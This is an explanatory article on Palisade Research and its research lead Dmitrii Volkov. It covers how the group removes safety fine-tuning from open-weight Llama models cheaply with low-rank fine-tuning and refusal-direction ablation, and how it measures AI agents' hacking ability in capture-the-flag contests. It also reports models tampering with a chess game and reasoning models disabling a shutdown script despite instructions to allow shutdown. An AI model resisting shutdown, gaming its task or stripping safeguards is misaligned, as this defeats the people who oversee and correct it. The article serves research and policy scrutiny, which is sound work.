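# Dmitrii Volkov and Palisade Research's demonstrations of AI misbehaviour and hacking ability

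## Who Dmitrii Volkov is and why Palisade builds demonstrations

Dmitrii Volkov is a computer security researcher who leads research at Palisade Research, a nonprofit based in California. Palisade studies how well AI systems can hack and deceive, and whether people can stay in control of them. It is best known for its demonstrations, which are small, concrete experiments that let outsiders watch an AI system do something few people expected. Since 2023 its staff have stripped the safety training from models that anyone can download, entered AI systems in hacking contests, run decoy servers to catch AI attackers, and recorded models tampering with a chess game instead of playing it. Palisade also lists some lighter projects among its work. FoxVox, a browser extension from 2024, rewrites web pages to show how a site could push a hidden agenda. Ursula, a program from the same month, needs only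 a person's name to find recordings of them online and build a fake of their voice.

### Volkov and the organisation

Volkov came to AI from systems programming. According to Palisade Research's team page, he worked on compilers (programs that translate source code into a form machines can run) at the software company JetBrains, and on operating systems at the security firm Kaspersky. He then began a PhD at Purdue University combining cybersecurity with formal methods (using mathematics to check that software does what its designers intended), but dropped out to join Palisade. As of February 2026, the page lists him as Head of Research. Other pages use "research lead", apparently for the same job.

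He described his earlier work more fully in a TechBullion interview, *Dmitrii Volkov on the Intersection of AI, Cybersecurity, and Formal Methods*. At Kaspersky he set up a small formal methods lab and argued against proving the whole operating system correct, because it would have cost too much. His team instead built simplified mathematical models of two critical parts, the security monitor and the mechanism programs use to pass messages to each other, so that engineers could find design errors before writing the code. At eQualitie he worked on CENO, a tool for countries such as Iran where the government may cut the cable to the outside internet. Once a web page is inside the country, CENO lets phones pass it to one another. By his count it reached over 28,000 users. He also analysed the mood of an online community and found a striking match between a shift in its messages and a real event.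 He brought in a colleague to challenge the finding before he ran any formal statistics.

Jeffrey Ladish, the executive director, started Palisade after helping to build the information security programme at the AI company Anthropic. He has given most of the public explanation for why the organisation exists. Volkov has said more about how it does research than about the larger risk.

On its team page, Palisade Research states its mission as helping people and institutions gain the understanding they need to "avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". It tells donors that it studies the offensive capabilities of today's AI systems to understand the risk of losing control to them forever. Its audience is mostly outside the research community. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade reported briefing dozens of policymakers that year,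 including members of Congress and executive branch officials, and described a full-time presence in Washington. Some of the briefings covered other groups' research, because many central results had not reached Washington. Palisade also advises people who speak about AI in public, and it has hired a former writer and director of the science channel Veritasium to make videos.

### Some terms

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights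 can fine-tune the model again for their own purposes.

An agent is a language model run in a loop, issuing commands, seeing the results and deciding what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions; Ladish usually calls it "scaffolding". He gave Filan (2024) an example from early 2024 in the podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. A junior researcher he supervised had built a harness that let an AI system hire people through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. The system hired one worker to fill balloons and bring them to an address, and another to do the same with greeting cards, which a chatbot without a harness could not have done. Ladish concluded that a test of an AI system always measures a model together with a harness, and that nobody knows in advance how much a better harness would add. He also expects later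 models to need less of this help, so what a model can do now with a lot of help roughly indicates what later models will do without it.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. A hypothesis behind much of Palisade's recent work is that this kind of training produces systems that pursue a goal relentlessly and go around obstacles even when people would rather they stopped.

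Palisade borrows the term "existence proof" from mathematics for a result showing that a behaviour occurs at least once, without showing how often or why. Such a result establishes more about a model's capability (what it can do when asked) than about its propensity (what it tends to do unasked). If an agent has broken into a server once, then it can break into that server. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that it can't, since the agent might have succeeded with a better harness. But if a model has once broken a rule without being told to, almost everything of practical interest is still unknown, including whether it would do so again under a slightly different instruction.

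### The case for demonstrations

The argument for spending a research budget this way has four premises, and Volkov and Ladish do not supply them equally.

*Institutions must understand the risk before dangerous systems arrive.* This premise comes from Ladish and from Palisade as an organisation. Volkov does not argue for it in his talk or his interview. Ladish told Filan that human-level general AI might be ten years away or two, and that even a 10% chance of two years would justify drastic precautions. He wanted governments to decide in advance which developments should trigger a halt, such as AI systems building a successor more than twice as good with no human involvement. Palisade has said that the US government has little capacity to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI, and almost no power to limit systems that pose it. Its staff therefore want to have draft policies ready and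 to be the people officials call when something new happens. The premise depends only partly on Ladish's forecast, because legislatures are slow and a country that expected the danger in ten years would still have reason to start early.

Volkov told TechBullion that demonstrations are "much more powerful than any abstract warnings". He described showing the legislative director of a California state senator what a model without its safety training would do. He said the reaction was immediate and visceral, and that the meeting inspired later legislative work. Ladish says people get lost in talk of superintelligence and need something to ground their intuitions. He was surprised that many officials did not know that cheap fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals, which researchers considered obvious.

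The evidence for this premise is anecdotal and comes from people with a stake in it. In Ladish's anecdote, officials learned a simple technical fact from a demonstration. In Volkov's, a legislative director had a strong emotional response, but may or may not have understood the risk better afterwards. Palisade has made some effort to check what people understand. According to a staff member, in 2025 it ran about 65 sessions with small groups of paid participants, in which staff tried to explain the AI situation, noted what people misunderstood, then revised the material and tried again.

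*Today's models already show small instances that are safe to study.* Ladish holds that researchers can learn about later systems by studying present ones, which do little harm themselves. Volkov comes close to this premise when he lists the controversial things Palisade sometimes says, including that agents might scheme without anyone prompting them to. The premise needs a reason to think that the small instances will grow into large ones, which no single experiment provides. For capabilities, Ladish's answer is to test the last generation of models and the current one, and look at the slope. That works for hacking, where scores can rise from model to model. It works less well for misbehaviour, because developers can train away a particular misbehaviour once somebody has publicised it, and a falling rate might then mean that the problem is solved or only that it has become harder to see.

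*One clear instance refutes the claim that models never do this.* Logically, this is the safest of the four premises. It belongs to Palisade Research and Ladish more than to Volkov. Palisade concedes that current behavioural research mostly yields existence proofs, which reveal less than researchers would like about when and why models act as they do. The value of the refutation depends on whether anyone influential believed the claim. Many researchers did not, but a legislator who thinks of AI as a tool that simply does what its makers built it to do may well believe something close to it, and would learn something from a single case.

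### Making the results traceable

Opponents will attack demonstrations that are meant to influence legislators, and Volkov has more to say about this than about any other part of the problem. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, a short talk to the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in March 2025, Volkov (2025) began with reputational risk. Palisade's work comes up in Senate hearings and draws millions of views on Twitter, and some of its claims are contentious. He recalled a viral thread that accused the group of parroting extraordinary claims. The team showed the thread's author the data, and by Volkov's account the author retracted the accusation. He argued that much AI research could not survive such a challenge, because many papers come without code or data and researchers commonly publish transcripts of a few selected runs. He considered the social sciences a better model,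 since researchers there record the intake of data and every later change to it, and people lose their jobs when investigators find inconsistencies in that record.

He used the chess study to show how this works. The experiment has an ordinary shape: agents attempt the task many times, a language model scores the attempts, people score them too, and the authors plot charts and write a paper. Palisade adds a safeguard at each step:

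- An outside tracing provider records every call to a language model as it happens. The researchers cannot edit the record afterwards, so they cannot attribute to a model words it never produced.
- All experiment data, including the scores from successive scoring designs, goes into the same shared repository as the code. Volkov's rule is "If it's not in the repo, it's not in the paper."
- Charts come from continuous integration, a system that rebuilds outputs automatically from the stored code and data. A collaborator can open the latest chart, or the chart as it stood at an earlier version, and see what changed between them.
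- The same system builds the paper itself, so no figure can depend on a private fix on one researcher's laptop.

A reader who doubts a 13% figure in a chart can then trace it to the model or person who assigned the scores, and from there to the transcripts held by the outside provider.

This is a good defence against altered transcripts. It also guards against cherry-picking, as long as the repository holds every run and outsiders can read it. Outsiders do not always have that access. Palisade withheld the weights, code and training method of its first work on removing safety training, for fear of misuse. An outside log can show that the recorded calls took place, but not that nobody made others elsewhere. Researchers also decide which behaviour to look for, how to word the task and what counts as misbehaviour before the first call is logged, so a perfectly documented experiment can still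 be slanted.

### Objections

Critics raised this point when Palisade posted its fundraising appeal on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. Much of the argument was about whether the chess result should be called "cheating", but critics also objected more generally to evidence from advocates, because an organisation that wants to persuade people of a conclusion will run the experiments it expects to support it. One critic said outsiders could reasonably give such a result no weight until it was independently replicated, whether the conclusion was that AI is dangerous or that cigarettes are safe, and even if it was true. A more sympathetic commenter's observation may be more damaging. If the chess models had played fair, Palisade and its allies would not have announced that there was no problem, because their belief rests on an argument about much more capable systems.

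Ladish replied that expecting a result is different from fixing it. He said that researchers who suspected cigarettes cause cancer were motivated too, and that the good ones reported negative findings and avoided overstatement because bad methods would have damaged their cause. He added that Palisade publishes its transcripts and code for these experiments, and that he had often failed to predict which models would misbehave. Palisade has also published at least one partly reassuring result. In February 2025 it reported, from a joint project with the research institute RAND, that extra training on biological texts was unlikely to make a model a better laboratory assistant for an attacker, although other methods probably would. One such report doesn't show that Palisade publishes all its reassuring results, but it is evidence against the idea that it publishes only frightening ones. Ladish's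 reply is weaker on how Palisade chooses its questions, because publishing code doesn't help with that. The best remedy there is the one a commenter proposed, that Palisade state its leanings in its papers and that groups with no political aims run similar studies.

A related objection is that an alarming result may depend on how many test settings a team tried. Suppose, for illustration, that one setting in twenty produces alarming behaviour through some quirk of its wording. If *p* is that proportion and *n* is the number of settings tried, the chance of finding at least one such setting is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is about 10% for a team that tries two settings and about 92% for a team that tries fifty. The published transcript looks the same either way, so a reader who does not know *n* cannot tell a common behaviour from a rare one.

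The commenters made this argument about Palisade's 2025 shutdown study, in which some reasoning models disabled a script meant to turn them off, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The team replied that it had found the behaviour in roughly the second thing it tried, and that readers could see nearly all of its exploratory runs. It also said it would admit in a revised paper that it had gone looking for the behaviour expecting to find it.

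That is the right kind of answer because it supplies the missing *n*. It also extends Volkov's rule to the early attempts that papers usually leave out, where the rule matters most. Palisade's side also accepted that with enough searching one can probably get a model to show almost any fairly simple behaviour, so sceptics are entitled to ask how long the search took. For 2026, Palisade planned to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically, which would start to show when a behaviour appears instead of documenting single cases.

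The last worry was that overselling demonstrations backfires. The commenter who raised it was speaking of demonstrations in general and disclaimed any view of Palisade. If campaigners present a minor misbehaviour as the danger itself, a company can patch it and declare the problem solved, and campaigners who object will seem to be changing their criteria. Regulation may target the wrong thing. Weak claims that go unchallenged today will face well-funded scrutiny once serious rules are under consideration. The same commenter distinguished examples that help someone understand a claim from examples offered as proof that it is true, and problems start when the first kind is taken for the second.

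Ladish's defence is that he and his colleagues have said openly that they do not think current models pose the danger that most concerns them, the loss of human control. But people who cite the results do not always include this caveat. Representative Scott Perry, citing Palisade at a House hearing, said that the AI had sometimes chosen to further its own goals over those of the people who wrote the code. Palisade's staff explain such behaviour more modestly, saying that the models were pushing too hard to finish the task they had been given. The fundraising appeal reprints Perry's words as a sign of the research's reach, without correcting them.

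## Removing safety training from open-weight models

In its first published experiments, Palisade studied what happens to a model's refusals after the developer releases the model for download. In three papers between late 2023 and July 2024, Palisade's researchers described fine-tuning Meta's open-weight models until they almost stopped refusing harmful requests. Volkov's colleagues wrote the first two papers, and he wrote the third alone.

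### Refusals and how researchers count them

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta described its method in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its second generation of models. Its staff collected prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, paired them with safe responses, and trained the model to imitate those responses. Meta hired over 350 people for this step. Its staff then trained a second model to score answers for safety, and used reinforcement learning to push the main model towards high scores. Finally, they generated answers with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the prompt. They fine-tuned the model on those answers without the instruction, so that it would behave as if the instruction were always there.

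To find out how much of this training survives an attack, researchers use the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model tries to answer instead of refusing. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, defined it as

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ clf(LLM(*p*ᵢ), *b*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of test prompts, *p*ᵢ is one prompt, *b*ᵢ is the forbidden behaviour the prompt asks for, and LLM(*p*ᵢ) is the model's reply. The classifier, clf, is often another language model. It gives 1 if the reply matches the forbidden behaviour and 0 if not, and the formula averages these marks over all the prompts.

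Volkov warned that the rate measures how often a model tries to answer, not how good its answers are. A model that replied with gibberish could still score highly, and a request for malware counts as a success even if the code does not compile. Comparing rates between papers is also risky because, by his count, the literature contains 11 versions of the measure, most with their own test prompts.

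### From $200 to under 50 cents

The first two papers came out of a summer fellowship in 2023, in which Ladish supervised junior researchers. For *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat to remove its refusals. This cut the model's refusal rate on a standard list of 520 harmful instructions from 99% to 2%. A human rater scored the altered model's answers to 783 other requests between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful" on average. The team estimated that the computing time to train the original model cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times the cost of removing the refusals.

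Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to the largest model in the family, again for under $200 and on a single GPU. The altered version refused 5 of the 783 requests, compared with 744 for the original, and scored no lower on two tests of general ability. Fine-tuning was much more effective than a simple prompting trick, which needs no access to the weights but left the original models refusing between 35% and 55% of requests on the standard list.

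Volkov's paper began as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment, where he was a runner-up for a research prize. By then Meta had released Llama 3. Using standard methods on one GPU, he removed the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter version in 5 minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to 1 minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. Volkov described the saving as three- to fivefold, which fits the smaller model, but the larger model's time fell by a factor of only 1.5. The result fits in an add-on file of under 100 megabytes, which other people can attach to their own copy of Llama 3 without any training.

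Every method raised the smaller model's attack success rate, from about 4% to at least 96% for chemical and biological requests and from 18% to between 87% and 94% for cybercrime. The altered models mostly kept their ordinary abilities, losing no more than three percentage points on five of six general benchmarks. On the sixth, a test of school mathematics, the smaller model fell from 76% to 68% under the standard method. Volkov used shortened versions of these benchmarks, and some scores rose by more than four points for no obvious reason, so small changes in either direction mean little. Even so, the drop in mathematics makes the phrase "without compromising performance" in his conclusion a little too strong.

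Volkov also wrote that better algorithms had reduced the GPU time needed for removal from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The time did fall, but the size of the drop is less certain. He extrapolated the 2022 figure from a 2023 project that taught a small model to follow instructions. He also compared models of similar ability rather than similar size, so part of the reduction comes from an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024 matching a much larger one from a year or so earlier.

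Volkov promised a second version of his paper for August 2024, with reproducible evaluations and a direct comparison of answer quality between the altered and original models. As of January 2026, the paper's public listing showed only the original version, which lacks the measurement he had planned for his claim that the harmful answers look "reasonably good to the naked eye".

### Why removal is cheap

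A model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every number in them. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes each original matrix *W* and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, where *r* is called the rank, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns.

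An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix holds 67.1 million numbers. With a rank of 16, the two thin matrices together hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144, which is 256 times fewer. At that rank, *BA* can shift the model's behaviour along only 16 independent directions at that point, but a change as simple as "stop refusing" seems to need very few. The add-on file is so small because everyone's copy of *W* is identical, so an attacker needs to share only the thin matrices.

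Volkov also tried two newer approaches. One leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small edit to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The other needs no training. It compares activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a "refusal direction", then removes that component so that the model can no longer represent refusal.

Ladish told Filan that a few training steps are enough to remove safety fine-tuning because it does not delete what the model learned from the internet. It teaches the model not to say certain things, and a few examples of saying them undo that training. He was confident that an altered model would also answer questions on subjects missing from its new training data, and gave anthrax as a hypothetical example. Lermen and colleagues found that their model refused fewer copyright requests even though their training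 data had left out that subject.

Filan objected that if refusing is such a shallow habit, it should be as easy to teach as to remove. Ladish said he did not really understand the mechanism, but suggested that refusal might be "shallow over a pretty large surface area". On this view, teaching a model to refuse is harder than getting it to stop because the developer has to cover every language and format in which someone might ask.

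### Should developers release the weights?

Critics of open release argue from these results that safety fine-tuning does not limit the misuse of a released model, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and anyone can remove the refusals for a few dollars at most. They conclude that a developer should decide whether to release a model based on what it could do without refusals.

Volkov wrote that releasing weights compromises safety, but his paper recommends no policy. His colleague Gade and co-authors urged developers to assess the risks from fine-tuning before any release. A forum post on the 70B study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, encouraged Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models. In *unRLHF*, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) presented the work as a case against open weights. Ladish also argued that if a company made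 a very capable system safe by fine-tuning, a rival who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and would want to if the safeguards slowed the system down.

Model weights almost certainly cannot be recalled once they are public. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but someone leaked it publicly within a couple of weeks. Keeping weights private does not make refusals secure either. OpenAI kept ChatGPT-3.5 on its own servers and let customers fine-tune it only through its service. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that fine-tuning on just 10 harmful examples still made the model answer most harmful prompts. Even harmless training data weakened its safeguards. Volkov later worked on the same problem in GPT-4o, again through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI can screen training data, monitor customers and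 close the service, while Meta has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer.

Later research supports the claim that refusals are easy to remove, and uses a better measure than attack success rates. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, based on compliance and on how specific and convincing the answers were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. When the team dropped the general ability requirement, some models scored as very harmful but may have been too damaged to help anyone, a weakness Volkov had warned about in his own measure.

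Volkov forecast that the cost of removal would fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. Hossain and colleagues measured damage, not price, so their results do not show whether it did. The answer matters little for models of the size Volkov tested, because a fall from $2.50 to $0.25 does not change who can afford it. Model size matters more, because the memory needed for low-rank fine-tuning grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. Some open-weight models now have almost 3 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as the largest Llama 3 that Volkov altered. Fine-tuning them takes many GPUs, so removal no longer costs "cents", though it still costs a tiny fraction of what training such a model does.

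The conclusion that safety fine-tuning does not limit misuse is slightly too strong, because refusals still stop people who use a model as released. But those people can avoid refusals without doing any fine-tuning, by using altered versions that others publish. Volkov noted that a good altered version of Llama 3 70B appeared 20 days after Meta's release. Some developers also release models with little safety training to remove. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found in 2026 that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, did not block requests for help with offensive hacking.

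Defenders of open release have a better reply, which is that risk should be judged by what an unrestricted model lets people do that they could not already do with web search and existing tools. Ladish accepted this test. He said there is basically no difference if something takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds to get from Llama. He also said that the altered Llama 2 would answer any question but was "just not that smart", and Lermen and colleagues described the misuse risk from the models of their time as limited. None of the BadLlama papers compared people using an altered model with people using a search engine, so they cannot show how much harm removing refusals adds.

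In Ladish's view, very few people want to commit mass murder with a disease, and the danger is that AI might multiply the number of them who could. Hacking worried him more in the near term, because it requires little besides knowledge and criminals already make money from it. He also thought the usual analysis of added risk omits the most important possibility, that somebody builds a far more capable and autonomous system on top of released weights.

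Open release also has benefits. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists transparency, open research and access that does not depend on a few companies. Open release also helps safety research, since Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models only because the developers had released the weights.

Removing safety training is likely to add more risk as models improve. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* estimates effective danger by multiplying a model's score on questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. For example, a model that gets 70% of the questions right but complies with 5% of requests would score 0.035. Without its refusals, it could score up to 0.70. A model that got every question wrong would score zero with or without refusals. In tests on Llama 3 models, the gap between the versions with and without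 refusals was wider for larger models. A release that added little risk in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If fine-tuning can only hide knowledge, a developer could try to avoid teaching it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning on biothreat text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred.

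This is the most promising result so far for open weights, though it comes from small models and a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for real danger. Defences also tend to look worse when outsiders attack them. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so others can check. They also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and search combined.

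Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model 81%. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

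One likely reason is that the model inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company cut security material from an intermediate training stage and from the later reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks in both. The subject probably matters too. A model can be good at most things without knowing facts about pathogens, but finding a flaw in software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it. Lermen and colleagues had objected in their paper on Llama 2 that filtering does not help where the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same.

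The 81% figure is also for the model as Moonshot released it. Anyone with the weights could fine-tune it on the kind of material the company left out, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how much of the missing ability this would restore.

The cut may still have mattered more than its size suggests if the release is judged by the risk it added. A rival open model from DeepSeek, which attackers could already download, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, at 81%, but without the filtering it would have beaten DeepSeek's model and given attackers a higher-scoring model to download.

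## Measuring how well AI agents hack

Moonshot's score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, like any such result, depends on the harness as well as the model. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Volkov claims in each of his hacking studies that a low score may reflect too little elicitation rather than the limits of the model.

Meta reported that language models scored 5% on exploiting buffer overflows, bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Google's security researchers then redesigned the agent and scored 100%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), including Volkov, cited this result in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* and set out to raise the score on another popular test in the same way.

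### Solving a benchmark with ordinary methods

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, each challenge hides a string of text, the flag, that proves the solver broke in. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a practice site at high school level. In 2023 its creators found that GPT-4 could solve 40. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 it attempted. In 2024 EnIGMA, an agent with specially built interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. By December of that year the Palisade team had solved 81 of 85, or 95%. According to the team's paper, Volkov contributed the original idea and the evaluation method, and Turtayev designed and ran the experiments.

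The agent worked in a cycle called ReAct, short for reasoning and action. In each turn, the model wrote a thought about what it had seen so far, chose a command, and read the output. In one task, it tried a disk-forensics command several times until it worked, then used a second command to print the file containing the flag. GPT-4o ran this cycle for up to 30 turns. Shortly before turn 12, a stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote a plan. The agent had five tries at each task and started afresh each time. The team also let it see its full history of commands and installed the hacking tools it had tried to use.

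The team changed one part of the agent at a time to find out which parts mattered. Replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model cut the score from 81 tasks to 71. Removing the required format for submitting commands cut it to 73, and allowing 10 turns instead of 30 cut it to 77. Removing the planning step lowered the score by only three tasks, as did removing the extra tools. Losses that small may be due to chance, since the same agent often solved a task on one try and failed it on the next.

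The best evidence for the claim about elicitation is the change in GPT-4o's own score. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one try per task in roughly the original harness, and 79 with five tries per task in the improved harness, where it also wrote the plan. The comparison with DeepMind's 24 of 81 is weaker evidence because DeepMind tested a different model.

Palisade's 95% score excludes 15 of the 100 tasks: twelve needed web resources that no longer existed, two needed a model that could see images, and one had an out-of-date answer. If these count as failures, Palisade's score drops to 81%, which is still clearly better than EnIGMA's 72%, but by a smaller margin.

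The team also worried that the models' training data contained the answers. They told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the team thought might mean the tasks were easy. In ordinary testing, an agent working on one task used a web address that belonged to another. The team concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark. Leaving out all nine tasks would still give a score of at least 72 out of 76, but this doesn't rule out an effect on the remaining tasks, because partial memory of a task can help a model that can't recite the flag.

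GPT-4o in the original harness solved about 30% of tasks in one try, but only 50% in ten. If it had a 30% chance of solving every task, and its tries were independent, ten tries would have solved 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of them. The tasks must therefore have varied in difficulty, with some that it solved nearly every time and many that it almost never solved. Extra tries reveal abilities that a model shows unreliably, but do little for tasks that are beyond the model in that harness.

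### Contests against people

One team can improve its own agent for weeks and still miss something another team would find, so Volkov's next idea was to offer prizes and let outsiders compete. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two contests that Palisade joined with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions.

The first, AI vs. Humans, took place over 48 hours in March 2025. It drew 403 teams and set 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Agents could solve all of them on their own machines, without attacking a remote server. Palisade had picked challenges so that its own ReAct agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. The best of these, CAI, came 20th overall. Its makers had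 spent about 500 hours on its harness, while an individual competitor spent 17 hours and also solved 19. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 19 too, though Palisade had entered it with little more than a prompt about capture-the-flag contests. The challenges were too easy to show which of the strong agents was better. Palisade had underestimated AI hackers, although it had already written a paper about others doing so.

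A week later, agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest with 8,129 teams and a wider range of challenges. CAI solved 20 of 62 and finished 859th. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only 5. Petrov and Volkov explained that their harness could not deal with remote machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Its score is therefore another low result that partly reflects the testers' setup. But about 20 challenges did not require remote machines, so this limitation does not explain the whole shortfall.

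CAI's rank has a similar problem. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity AI* that they stopped their agent after three hours, when it ranked 22nd, and that human teams overtook it while it was idle. They sell security AI, so they have an interest in the higher rank, which also makes the agent look better than it was because many people had barely started by then. Still, a rank of 859 after several days is weak evidence of what CAI could have done if it had kept running.

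Petrov and Volkov used the results to estimate a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that AI completes half the time. For Cyber Apocalypse, it was about one hour of a median participant's time. They write in their abstract that agents can "reliably" solve such challenges, which is too strong for a 50% success rate. But the estimate may be too low if the best agent ran for only three hours.

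*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, November 2025) reports results from three harder contests. This time the researchers used almost no harness. People pasted each challenge into ChatGPT and asked for a solution, or used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When an answer failed, they showed the model the error message. GPT-5 came 25th in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's top contests, just behind the team then ranked third in the world. It came 49th of 474 teams in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF.

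In one of the ASIS challenges, solvers received 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing program, and had to recover the secret key. The program hid the key by flipping bits at random, but it flipped them about 42% of the time instead of 50%. GPT-5 found a way to get 760 noisy readings of each bit of the key. About 319 of those readings should be 1 if the bit is 0, and about 441 if it is 1. The gap is far larger than chance variation, so counting the 1s reveals the key. Only 32 of 368 teams solved this challenge. GPT-5 took 35 minutes, and the fastest human team took 25. The median time for human teams was almost six hours, but this is measured from when the organisers published the challenge, so it includes time teams spent asleep or on other problems.

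All these rankings depend on who counts as a competitor. Many teams register for a contest and never solve anything.

| Contest | Best AI rank | Share of registered teams | Share of teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 20 | top 5% (of 403) | top 13% (of 158) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | top 11% (of 8,129) | top 22% (of 3,994) |
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25 | top 3% (of 715) | top 7% (of 368) |

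Petrov and Volkov led with the more flattering figures for the first two contests, though they also gave the stricter ones. For GPT-5, Palisade led with the stricter figure. The stricter count measures skill better because it leaves out teams that never took part.

Petrov and Volkov proposed that governments and AI companies pay for "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the best performance from AI on a given task. Hundreds of CTFs take place each year, and the AI vs. Humans prize pool was only $7,500. The main difficulty is attracting the right entrants. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although the makers of CAI came forward on their own. Petrov and Volkov suspected that such companies already had customers and no need to prove themselves in public. Only two AI teams entered the second contest. A bounty can raise the best known score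 cheaply, but the people with the strongest agents may not have entered.

### What agents can do now

Writing about GPT-5, Reworr and colleagues said that AI could not yet carry out a full hacking operation by itself and needed people to link the steps together. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses this and other simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether agents can break in and take over. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

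AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said the speed of progress had surprised it.

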